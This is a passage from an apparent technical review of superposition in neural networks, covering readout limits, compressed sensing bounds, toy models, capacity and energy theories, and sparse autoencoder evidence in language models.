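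| Active features | Standard deviation of cross-talk | False alarms per input | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.003 | almost none |
| 20 | 0.14 | 2 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 126 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 563 | 5.6 |

Changing the threshold doesn't make the readout in the last row accurate. At a threshold of 1, false alarms drop to about eight, but the readout then misses half of the active features.

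The variance of the cross-talk is the number of active features divided by the number of dimensions, which matches the $P/N$ of a Hopfield network. It does not depend on the total number of features. Adding features only creates more chances for a false alarm, and with a million features on random directions and ten active, the layer would produce only 0.29 false alarms per input.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turns this reasoning into a guarantee. For any particular set of $k$ active features, random directions keep the error of every reading below $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ if

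$$m \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2d}{\delta}$$

For ten active features out of 10,000, an error below 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, this requires about 1,160 dimensions. The bell-curve estimate, which counts readings that are too low as well as too high, gives a failure rate of about 0.6% with only 1,000 dimensions, so the guarantee is somewhat cautious. Vompa also simulated layers with up to 512 dimensions, 4,096 features and 24 active features. The bell-curve estimate was close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare, which is the relevant case here.

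### Squared error gives a different verdict

With ten active features, the readings are accurate enough to identify nearly every feature, but their squared error is large. Each feature is active on one input in 1,000, so its variance is about 0.001, while the cross-talk has a variance of about 0.01. That makes $R^2$ about −9, far worse than always guessing the average. Nearly all of the squared error comes from small errors on thousands of absent features. Replacing each reading with 1 or 0 according to the threshold removes nearly all of these errors and raises $R^2$ above 0.999.

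Better weights help much less. Shi and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the total squared error of any linear readout is at least $\sigma^2(d-m)$. Here that is $9{,}000\sigma^2$, compared with $10{,}000\sigma^2$ for always guessing each feature's mean, so the average $R^2$ cannot exceed 0.1. In general, the ceiling is $m/d$, which is why a linear readout of two features on one axis reached 0.5.

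A layer that represented 1,000 features with one dimension each and left out the other 9,000 would also have an error of $9{,}000\sigma^2$. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also conclude that, in the simple autoencoders they study, overlapping directions do no better than perpendicular ones when the readout is purely linear.

### Serving every combination

Errors occur on one input in 350, but they are concentrated on inputs with particular combinations of active features. The features' directions determine which combinations cause false alarms. An absent feature typically has ten others whose overlaps with it average about 0.11. If those ten are the active ones, the absent feature's reading is about 1.07, more than the feature itself would produce. The five with the largest overlaps are enough to exceed the threshold. A network whose inputs often contained such a combination would make the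 same mistake every time it appeared.

Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for a single linear readout to recover the values of $d$ features, each between −1 and 1, with error below $\varepsilon$ when any $k$ of them are active. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, a width of order $k^2 \log d$ is enough. If every overlap is smaller than $\varepsilon/k$, the interference from $k$ active features totals less than $\varepsilon$, even when their contributions all have the same sign. Random directions have overlaps that small once the width is of order $\log d/(\varepsilon/k)^2$, which equals $k^2 \log d/\varepsilon^2$.

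The harder half of their result is that no cleverer arrangement does much better. The width must be at least of order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{d}{k}$$

even if the readout weights differ from the feature directions. The argument starts from the table of overlaps between every readout and every feature. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most $m$. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small numbers elsewhere must have high rank. If $m$ is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$. Turán's theorem about graphs then implies that such pairs are very numerous, so numerous that some readout suffers that much interference from at least $2k$ features. At least $k$ of these interfere in the same direction, and activating those $k$ together pushes the error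 past $\varepsilon$.

Applying a threshold or a ReLU after the weighted sum does not remove this limit. Garg and colleagues prove a bound of the same order even when the task is only to tell present features from absent ones. An increasing function cannot reverse the order of the readings, so if an absent feature has a higher reading than a present one, the function cannot correct the error. Thresholds remove the small errors that are most common on typical inputs, but leave the large errors on the worst inputs.

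Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a thresholded readout of well-spread directions can handle up to about $m/\log d$ active features on random inputs, but only about $\sqrt{m}$ in the worst case. Their small example is an equiangular tight frame of 50 directions in 25 dimensions, where every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7. When four features are active, interference can raise the reading of an absent feature to 4/7 or lower the reading of a present one from 1 to 4/7. No threshold works for every set of four, so correct readout is guaranteed only for up to three active features. They also show an input with six active features that a threshold of 6/7 reads correctly.

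The constants in these growth rates are large. To guarantee an error below 0.5 for every combination of ten active features out of 10,000, the random construction would need about 15,000 dimensions, more than the 10,000 needed to give each feature its own. The construction saves dimensions when the list of features is longer, since a billion features would need only about 34,000.

### Solving for the active features

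A weighted sum treats each feature separately. An alternative is to look for the set of features that best explains the whole activation vector. With 1,000 activities and 10,000 unknown feature values, infinitely many sets of values fit exactly, but few of them are sparse. Checking every sparse set would take far too long. Basis pursuit instead chooses the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, which can be found efficiently by linear programming.

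The French example shows how this works. With "is in French" along (0.8, 0.6), "mentions a dog" along (0.6, −0.8) and "is a recipe" along (1, 0), an English recipe produces the activities 1 and 0. Reading along the French direction gives 0.8, which is wrong. Two of the possible explanations are:

- recipe 1, with absolute values adding up to 1
- French 0.8 and dog 0.6, with absolute values adding up to 1.4

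Basis pursuit correctly picks the recipe because every other explanation has a larger sum. It also gets a French recipe right. But it fails on a French text about a dog, which produces the activities 1.4 and −0.2. The true values add up to 2, while recipe 1.25 and dog 0.25 produce the same activities and add up to only 1.5, so basis pursuit picks those instead. In this plane, it cannot reliably recover two active features out of three.

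In wide layers the method tolerates far more. Theorems by Emmanuel Candès, David Donoho, Terence Tao and others founded compressed sensing, which reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements. Candès and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, showed that a linear program does this very accurately when the measurements are random. Garg and colleagues state the classical result in terms of features. With a width of order $k \log(d/k)$, feature directions can be chosen so that basis pursuit exactly recovers every combination of $k$ active features.

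Recovery requires more than small overlaps between pairs of directions. If some combination of $2k$ directions adds up to zero, moving half of its terms to the other side of the equation gives two different sets of $k$ features with the same activation vector, so the features can't be recovered from that vector. In the French example, 0.8 × French + 0.6 × dog − recipe is such a combination. *Decoding by Linear Programming*, a 2005 paper by the same two mathematicians, introduced restricted isometry constants to measure how far a set of directions is from having such a combination. For every small group of directions, the constants compare the length of each combination with the length it would have if the directions were perpendicular. Random directions pass this test with high probability if the layer is wide enough. The method also has to be given the directions, and finding unknown ones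 is a separate problem.

More precise thresholds exist for random directions. *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, by Donoho and Tanner, derives them for layers with far fewer dimensions than features. *Average Case Recovery Analysis of Tomographic Compressive Sensing* (2012) distinguishes a weak threshold, up to which recovery succeeds with overwhelming probability, from a strong threshold, up to which it succeeds for every combination. The weak one is approximately

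$$k \approx \frac{m}{2\ln(d/m)}$$

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this gives 1,000/(2 × 2.3), or roughly 200 active features, all recovered with their exact values. The thresholded readout already produced 126 false alarms with 50 active features. The strong threshold is lower by a factor of about 2.7 in the limit. That would allow 80 active features here, which is probably an overestimate for a layer of this shape.

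| Readout | What the result covers | Sufficient width, apart from constants |
|---|---|---|
| One weighted sum per feature | Almost every combination, with error below $\varepsilon$ | $k \log d$ |
| One weighted sum per feature | Every combination, with error below $\varepsilon$ | $k^2 \log d$ |
| Basis pursuit | Every combination, exactly if there is no noise | $k \log(d/k)$ |

The contrast between $k^2$ and $k$ thus arises only when the readouts must succeed for every combination of features. For typical inputs, both need a width proportional to $k$. Basis pursuit has a smaller constant and recovers exact values, but it takes much more computation than a neuron's single weighted sum. Simpler methods work in rounds. Matching pursuit, for example, picks the feature with the largest reading, subtracts its contribution from the activation vector, and then reads the remainder, which no longer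 contains that feature's cross-talk.

### When no readout can succeed

Three directions in a plane at 120 degrees meet the Welch bound exactly, and their squared overlaps sum to the minimum of 1.5. But the directions sum to zero, so raising all three features by the same amount leaves the activity unchanged.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours, using one direction each for red, green and blue. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3). No readout can tell them apart, because both colours produce the same activation vector.

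Whether this matters depends on which inputs occur. If no value is negative and at least one of the three is always zero, the salmon pink is impossible and every remaining colour has its own point. A readout can then recover all three values exactly by subtracting the smallest of the three readings from each and dividing the results by 1.5. For example, when red and green are both 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which become 1, 1 and 0.

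If features can take negative values, the ambiguity returns, because red and green at 1 produce the same activity as blue at −1. Basis pursuit would choose blue at −1, because its total absolute value is smaller. The directions are the same in all these cases, so whether the features can be recovered depends on more than their geometry.

### Noise and finite precision

The counts so far assume that a readout gets the exact activity of every neuron. Suppose instead that each neuron in the 1,000-dimensional layer has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about three times what an active feature adds to any one neuron. The signal from all the neurons together is still 1, and the noise in a reading also has a standard deviation of 0.1, because the squares of the weights add up to 1.

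Vompa points out that the variances of cross-talk and noise add, so more noise leaves room for less cross-talk. With ten active features, cross-talk and noise each contribute a variance of 0.01. The total of 0.02 is the same as for 20 active features without noise. Adding the noise raises false alarms from 0.003 to about two per input. This calculation assumes that the noise is independent across neurons. Noise that shifts many neurons together along a feature's direction would not average out.

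Without noise or rounding, the number of dimensions would hardly limit how many features fit. A single neuron could represent 10,000 on-off features, all on one axis, if the first added 1/2 to its activity, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, since the binary digits of the activity would then show which features were active. But the twentieth feature would change the activity by only about a millionth, so even very slight noise would make it unreadable. Noise does less damage when features have overlapping directions in a wide layer, because a small error in the activity causes only a small error in the reading of each feature.

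Finite precision sets a limit that applies to every arrangement. Shi and colleagues consider activities between $-R$ and $R$ that a readout can distinguish only if they differ by at least $\Delta$. Each neuron then has at most $1 + 2R/\Delta$ distinguishable levels, and $m$ neurons together have at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{2R}{\Delta}\right)^m$$

distinguishable states. With activities between −1 and 1 and steps of 0.01, a neuron has 201 levels, which is 7.65 bits, and 1,000 neurons have about 7,650 bits. Specifying which 100 of 10,000 features are active takes only about 800 bits, so precision is not what makes the thresholded readout fail there. Specifying an arbitrary combination of 10,000 on-off features takes 10,000 bits. At this precision, some of those combinations must share a state however the directions are arranged.

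## When does a learning network let features share dimensions?

A layer may have room for thousands of overlapping directions without using them. Training changes the weights to reduce a loss, so features share dimensions if sharing lowers the loss, or if training stops at a solution that isn't the best. Most current theory starts from the toy model that Elhage and colleagues trained on artificial data, whose features they knew because they had chosen them.

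### The toy model

The input is a list of $n$ feature values. Each value is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into $m$ activities, and the same matrix, transposed and followed by a ReLU, rebuilds it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $b$ holds one adjustable constant (a bias) per feature. Training minimises the squared error

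$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ counts. Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and importance, and compared this model with one that lacks the ReLU.

The model without a ReLU represents the $m$ most important features at right angles and ignores the rest, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, the number of features the model represents depends on sparsity. In one experiment, the model had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

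The loss of the model without a ReLU shows what changes. It is roughly

$$\sum_i I_i (1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j (W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

The loss from unrepresented features shrinks as the model represents more of them, but the loss from interference grows as their directions overlap. In a linear model, the added interference always outweighs the gain from representing an extra feature. A ReLU removes negative interference when only one feature is active, and a slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference. The remaining loss comes from inputs with several active features, which become rare as features become sparser.

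### Own dimension, shared dimension or none

A network with one dimension for two features has three natural codes: it can represent only the first feature, represent only the second, or give them opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues compared the exact losses of these codes with trained models, using ten models for each combination of sparsity and importance.

The comparison is short enough to do by hand. Suppose each feature is active with probability $p$, the first has importance 1 and the second has importance $I$, no greater than 1. Dropping the second feature and always guessing its mean costs its variance times $I$, which is $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. Opposite directions of length one cause errors only when both features are active. Each reading is then off by the smaller of the two values, which costs $(1+I)p^2/6$ on average. Sharing is cheaper when

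$$p < \frac{4I}{2 + 5I}$$

The best code lets two equally important features share a dimension if they are active on less than 57% of inputs. (The limit was 50% for the features in the first section, which always had the value 1 when present.) If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the limit falls to 16%, and the best code drops the second feature when it is active more often than that.

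At the limit, the best length for the second feature's direction jumps from zero to one. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing, and found a similarly sharp boundary in their trained models.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

To study shapes, the same group gave 400 features equal importance and sparsity and trained models with 30 dimensions. They measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies:

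$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum includes the feature's overlap with itself, so a feature at right angles to all others has $D_i = 1$. In an opposite pair of unit vectors, each feature has $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. In a triangle, where the overlaps are −0.5, each has $1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$. As sparsity changed, the fractions clustered at a few values, each matching a shape:

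| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Fraction per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Opposite pairs dominated over a wide range of sparsity. Larger arrangements often consisted of smaller ones at right angles to each other. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle and an opposite pair perpendicular to it. Each feature in the triangle gets 2/3 of a dimension and each feature in the pair gets 1/2, for a total of 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3. The features in the triangle don't interfere with those in the pair.

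Real features are not equally common, and large enough differences in frequency change the shapes they form. In "Toy Models of Superposition", researchers started with five features arranged in a pentagon, each active 5% of the time, and made one of them rarer. The other directions moved into its space. When the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon stopped being the best solution, and the other four features formed two opposite pairs that left it out. The researchers suspect that such neat geometry is partly specific to the toy model.

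### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same fraction a feature's capacity. The capacities of all features in a layer add up to at most its number of dimensions, so the layer has a limited total to divide among them. In the best division, a little more capacity would help every feature with a fractional share equally. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity would help it more than that even at full capacity, and none if it would help less even at zero. Features therefore share dimensions only when capacity has diminishing returns. If each increment helps more than the last, the best division gives each feature either a whole dimension or none.

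The group worked this out exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, with fewer squaring neurons than features. Here $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is

$$(k-1)\sum_i (\|W_i\|^2 - v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j}(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

where $k$ is the average of $x_i^4$, known as the kurtosis. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a variable that is usually near zero but occasionally large. A high $k$ gives more weight to representing features and less to interference. The model lets features share dimensions only if $k > 3$, and then only those with importance in the range

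$$\frac{2\lambda}{k-1} < v_i < \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the importance at which a feature earns a whole dimension.

Suppose a feature is active with probability $p$, and when active it has a fixed size and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Its kurtosis is $1/p$, so it can share a dimension only if it is active on less than a third of inputs. At $p$ = 25%, the most important feature in the sharing range is only 1.5 times as important as the least important one. At $p$ = 5%, it is 9.5 times as important.

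The squaring network has the same three outcomes as the toy model, even though it computes something and the toy model only stores and rebuilds its input. Scherlis and colleagues prove that when the weights use the whole budget, they divide the features into blocks at right angles to one another. The geometry differs between the two networks because the toy model forms many small blocks, such as pairs and triangles, while the squaring network forms a single large one, so the small shapes depend on the architecture.

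*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) examines the blocks in 3,200 toy models, with 1,024 features in 16 to 512 dimensions. In every model, the capacities added up to nearly the number of dimensions. The paper proves that if they add up to exactly that number, the directions in each block cover its dimensions evenly, forming a tight frame. Polygons and the other shapes in the table are special cases of tight frames.

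Capacities that add up to nearly the number of dimensions are weak evidence that features are organized into blocks, because random directions come close to that total too. The capacities of 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions add up to about 909, out of a possible 1,000. A better test is to measure how much of each feature's direction lies within a single block. Ivanov and colleagues also measured this, but only in toy models. The blocks were clearest at low sparsity, while at high sparsity some features spread over several blocks.

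### Features that occur together

Most of these results assume that features occur independently. Elhage and colleagues also tried features that always became active together. Overlap between such features causes an error every time they are active, and the trained models placed them at right angles where possible. When two sets of ten such features shared ten dimensions, features within each set barely overlapped, although the layer as a whole was in superposition. The models placed features that never occurred together in opposite directions.

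When there were too few dimensions to put correlated features at right angles, the model placed them side by side. If they were also active often, the model merged them, representing their sum and losing the difference between them. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the first pair merged once the features were active more than about 5% of the time, and all three pairs had merged by about 25%.

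Prieto and colleagues applied the same autoencoder to word co-occurrences in real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words, and listed which of them appeared in each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave 1.6 million lists for training and 180,000 for testing. Each word is a feature with a known value, but words occur together in far more complicated ways than the paired features in earlier experiments.

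Interference can help a layer read features correctly. Suppose two words always occur together, and the layer gives both the same direction, with length 1/√2 (about 0.71). The squared length is 0.5, so each word contributes 0.5 to its own reading and 0.5 to the other's, and both readings are exactly 1. If only one word occurred, both readings would be 0.5 when they should be 1 and 0, but the words never occur separately, so this error never arises.

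Real words are less perfectly correlated, so the trained models combined this effect with the ReLU. "Christmas" alone in a list produced a reading of only 0.2. In 81% of test samples containing it, other words such as "December" brought the reading closer to 1. Listing all twelve months had almost no effect on the reading for "Christmas", because the months lay on a circle and their contributions nearly cancelled. For "Beatles" and the band members' surnames, the reading of a word on its own was almost useless, but in context it explained more than half of the variance. A negative bias and the ReLU suppressed most false readings of "Beatles" in similar texts that did not mention the band.

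Helpful interference also produced clusters of related words, such as sports or proper names. The clusters were distinct with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but they returned at 800 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay restores them because filtering out interference takes larger weights than using it. Filtering requires each feature's direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about the number of features. If the features vary together along only $m$ dimensions, a code that uses these correlations needs a total squared length of only $m$.

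At an $R^2$ threshold of 0.5, a model with 800 dimensions held the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition and another 4,073 in non-linear superposition. The other 5,400 or so words met neither criterion. Words that the model reconstructed poorly, with an $R^2$ below 0.3, still lay in sensible clusters, so a word's meaningful position does not prove that a readout can recover it.

A circle doesn't prove superposition either. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. The network represented the numbers in a circle, although they were uncorrelated in the training data. Its calculation required the sine and cosine of an angle, and plotting those two values gives a circle without any overlap between features.

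### Training against attacks

Interference makes a network easier to attack, because small changes to many unimportant features can add up to a large error in an important one. Elhage and colleagues searched for the most damaging small changes to the toy model's inputs. As superposition formed, the model became more than three times as vulnerable, and its vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks 80% as large as the input.

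Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, asked whether adversarial training gives features more room or reduces their number. He trained toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, computing half of the loss on attacked inputs. These models dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels he tested, which ranged from 78% to 90%. He then multiplied 30 of the features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, calling the smaller ones non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 every time, while ordinary training kept all 100 at 88% and 90% sparsity.

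The second result is less surprising given the size of the attacks. At 90% sparsity, a typical input in this experiment has a length of nearly 10. Each attack is a tenth as long as the average input, or about 1, while a small feature never exceeds 0.2. An attack can completely swamp any of these small features, so representing them hardly helps. The experiment shows that robustness training can reduce superposition by discarding features, but not which features a real network would discard, because real fragile features may be neither small nor unimportant.

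### Sharing with dimensions to spare

A network may mix features even when it has enough dimensions to keep them separate, which Lecomte and colleagues call incidental polysemanticity. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) and *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) both cite their result as an example of this. According to the first paper, the random weights at the start of training can place one neuron near several features.

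Features often end up sharing a neuron by chance, even when there are more neurons than features. Suppose training strengthens whichever neuron initially responds most to a feature, and this neuron is equally likely to be any of them. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron. On average, about five pairs will share one, even though each feature could have had its own neuron with 900 left over. Getting the average below one pair would take about 5,000 neurons.

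Training need not undo this. Like the earlier pair of features on one axis, two features that push a neuron in opposite directions and rarely coincide cause little error, so moving one to an empty neuron would barely reduce the loss. A polysemantic neuron therefore doesn't prove that a layer is short of dimensions. (Ivanov and colleagues use "incidental interference" for something else: unrelated features that share dimensions to save space because they rarely occur together.)

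### Energy and non-negative firing

Unlike the toy model, theories of biological networks assume that neurons cannot fire at negative rates and that firing uses energy. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), James Whittington and colleagues studied networks that must reproduce a set of variables exactly under both constraints. If the variables are statistically independent, each neuron responds to at most one variable in the solution that uses the least energy.

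Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found the exact condition for any dataset. Their model is linear and has more neurons than variables. Each neuron adds to its input the smallest constant that keeps its activity from going below zero. When the variables are uncorrelated and have mean zero, whether mixing them in one neuron saves energy depends on this constant, because the rest of the average squared activity is the same either way.

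Suppose two variables each range from −1 to 1. Two separate neurons need a constant of 1 each, for a total penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. A single neuron that responds to their sum needs a constant of 2 if both variables can be −1 at once, for a penalty of 4. But if their low values never coincide and the sum never goes below −1.2, the neuron needs a constant of only 1.2, for a penalty of 1.44. Mixing the variables in one neuron has the lower penalty whenever their sum stays above about −1.41.

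Whether the best code gives variables separate neurons or mixes them depends more on which extreme combinations of values occur than on how strongly the variables are correlated. In one test, removing a single data point from a corner of the range changed the best code from separate neurons to mixed ones.

The pattern also held for a non-linear network that had to identify which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region it was. When region and position were independent, separate neurons encoded them with the biological constraints but not without them. Removing corner combinations of region and position from the data caused neurons to mix the two, but removing the diagonal did not.

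Noise can push networks towards sparse activity. In *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, Bricken (2025) trained networks with 10,000 neurons to reconstruct small photographs from noisy versions. With more noise, fewer neurons were active at once, because a neuron held well below its threshold doesn't pass noise on. The networks stayed sparse after he gradually removed the noise. But sparse activity doesn't necessarily mean that each neuron represents one feature, because a sparse code can also represent each feature with a small group of neurons that it shares with other features.

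### Where the theories disagree

| Theory | Dimensions or neurons | Favours sharing or mixing | Favours separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model (Elhage and colleagues) | Too few | Rare features of similar importance | Frequent features, or one far more important than the rest |
| Capacity (Scherlis and colleagues) | Too few | Kurtosis above 3 and middling importance | Kurtosis of 3 or less |
| Word co-occurrence (Prieto and colleagues) | Too few | Correlated words, a narrow layer, weight decay | A wide layer |
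| Incidental polysemanticity (Lecomte and colleagues) | Enough | Features that start on the same neuron | Far more neurons than features |
| Energy and non-negativity (Dorrell and colleagues) | Enough | Extreme values that never coincide | Every extreme combination occurs |

The toy model and the energy theories differ most on rare, independent features. The toy model gives them overlapping directions, while the energy theories give each its own neuron. Both can be right, because the toy model has too few dimensions and the energy models have more than enough neurons. In incidental polysemanticity, features can end up sharing neurons even when there are more than enough, because training from a random start may not reach the best solution. The energy theories describe only that best solution.

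Correlation between features has no single effect either. The toy model gives correlated features separate dimensions when it has enough of them, while Prieto's word models let them overlap. Elhage and colleagues had already seen a weaker form of this overlap, with correlated features placed side by side. In the text data, thousands of words vary together along relatively few dimensions, so overlap can help many readings at once. In Dorrell's networks, correlation matters less than whether the extreme combinations of feature values can still occur.

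A penalty on weights encourages overlap in the word models, but its strength doesn't affect Dorrell's condition, which depends on the penalty on activity.

One of Elhage and colleagues' experiments nearly combines a shortage of neurons with the biological constraints. They put a ReLU on the compressed layer, so its five neurons could not go negative, and trained the model on ten features. When features were active on more than about half of the inputs, the model gave five of them a neuron each and dropped the rest. When they were active on 5% to 8% of inputs, the layer represented eight features and every neuron was polysemantic. Non-negative activity therefore does not prevent sharing when neurons are scarce, but training did not penalize activity, and an energy penalty could move the point at which sharing begins.

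## What is the evidence for superposition in language models?

Unlike with a toy model, researchers have no list of a language model's features. The most direct evidence of superposition would be a list of more features than a layer has dimensions, with a readout that recovers them all. Shi and colleagues found no such list for any trained network.

The existing evidence is less direct. Sparse autoencoders can describe a layer's activity with far more directions than the layer has dimensions, and people can label many of these directions. The labels are the weakest evidence, because random networks and random directions often score about as well. If editing a direction changes the model's output, that is better evidence that the direction matters, but it doesn't show that directions overlap. A relation between the width of language models and their loss is relevant to overlap, but only at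 the output layer.

### Word senses and compound words

The oldest evidence concerns word vectors, which represent each word by one fixed list of numbers. A word such as "bank" has one vector for all its unrelated senses. Arora and colleagues proved in 2018 that, under a simple statistical model of text, this vector is approximately a sum of one vector per sense, with more weight on the more common senses. Shi and colleagues report that Arora's group also recovered the sense vectors by sparse coding, which represents each word vector as a sum of a few entries from a learned list. One vector can therefore hold several meanings that can later be separated. These results are about fixed word vectors rather than the activity of a language model reading a sentence, where context often settles which sense applies.

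In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on Pythia, a family of open language models, to detect more than a hundred yes-or-no properties of text, allowing each probe only a few neurons. In the middle layers, they found single neurons that detected contexts such as French text or program code. In the early layers, a single neuron could distinguish a compound word such as "social security" from phrases that shared one of its words, such as "social media", but it also responded to unrelated phrases. For one compound, adding the activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations in the data.

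Superposition would produce this pattern, but so would the eight-neuron code for coloured shapes, in which no features overlap. No single neuron in that code isolates a green square, because the "green" neuron also responds to green circles, but the sum of the "green" and "square" neurons does so perfectly. The three neurons in Pythia could likewise represent three finer features that occur together only in the compound. Shi and colleagues note this possibility, and Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to have found more features than neurons.

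### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can only test for a property that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. The method comes from decades of work on sparse coding, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. It has two steps:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c$$

The first step turns the activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$, whose entries are the latents. Each row of $U$ holds the weights used to compute one latent. The second step rebuilds the activation vector as a sum of directions, the unit-length columns of $D$. The constants $b$ and $c$ are biases.

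To train the autoencoder, researchers run text through a language model and record the activation vectors at one place in it, often for hundreds of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). They then adjust $U$, $D$ and the biases to minimise

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most latents at zero. Without the penalty, a dictionary with two latents per neuron, one for positive activity and one for negative, could reconstruct every vector exactly, but we would learn nothing about features from it.

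The autoencoder's first step is the same thresholded weighted sum, so it has the same limits. For example, an autoencoder that used the three directions at 120 degrees in both $U$ and $D$, with no biases, would rebuild the vector exactly when one feature was active, but at only half its length when two were equally active. Basis pursuit could often do better, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued in 2024, without testing it, that the language model itself may be unable to use a feature that only a slow solver can find.

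The penalty also shrinks the latents' values. If a single latent should be 1, the loss is $(1-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the latent is 0.9 instead of 1. Newer designs avoid this. For example, a TopK autoencoder has no such penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each activation vector.

### Millions of latents

The dictionaries have become very large. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million latents on the activity of GPT-4. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained one with 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, although only about 12 million were ever active. Some of these latents responded to security flaws in code, others to deception or flattery. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues trained a related network with 10 million latents across all 18 layers of a model. This network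 reproduces what the layers compute as well as what they represent.

Researchers choose the number of latents before training, so these numbers are not counts of features. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models in 2024 and warned that even 30 million latents would not show that there are 30 million features. An autoencoder with more latents may, for instance, split one feature among several of them.

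There is better evidence that the activity has some sparse structure for a dictionary to find. In a comparison cited by Shi and colleagues, Gao and colleagues measured how reconstruction error changed as they increased the number of latents. For GPT-2 small, the error fell roughly as the number of latents to the power −0.26, so ten times as many latents reduced it by about 45%. For random bell-curve data with the same number of dimensions, the exponent was only −0.04, a reduction of about 9%. Language-model activity therefore has structure that the random data lacks, but the comparison does not show that this structure comes from training or that the latents match the model's own features.

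### Interpretable latents in random networks

Researchers usually score labels at this scale by having another language model describe each latent from the texts that activate it most, then testing how well the description predicts which other words activate the latent.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to Pythia models with random weights. They gave each autoencoder 64 latents per dimension, allowed 32 to be active at once, and scored a sample of 100. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the descriptions scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance in a further control that gave each token a new random input vector every time it occurred.

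That control suggests that the interpretable latents in random networks come from the input tokens. Even an untrained Pythia model gives each of its roughly 50,000 tokens a fixed vector, and its random layers pass on much of this information. The largest model has 4,096 dimensions, so the token vectors must overlap, but each position has only one token, which makes it easy to identify. A latent that responds to the token "dog" can therefore correctly describe a random network. Heap and colleagues found that latents in random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens.

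This preserved structure is one proposed explanation, and the other is that random layers add sparse structure of their own. Either way, a high average score does not show that the latents represent anything the model learned.

A model trained on chess games allows a stricter test, because researchers know the position on the board. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether latents could identify properties of the position, and latents from the trained network did far better than those from a random one. Heap and colleagues think that language differs because its meaningful concepts are already sparse in the input, which need not be true of a useful chess concept such as a fork. Even on the trained chess model, the best dictionary was much worse at identifying board properties than ordinary probes, which scored 0.98.

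### Interpretable latents in random dictionaries

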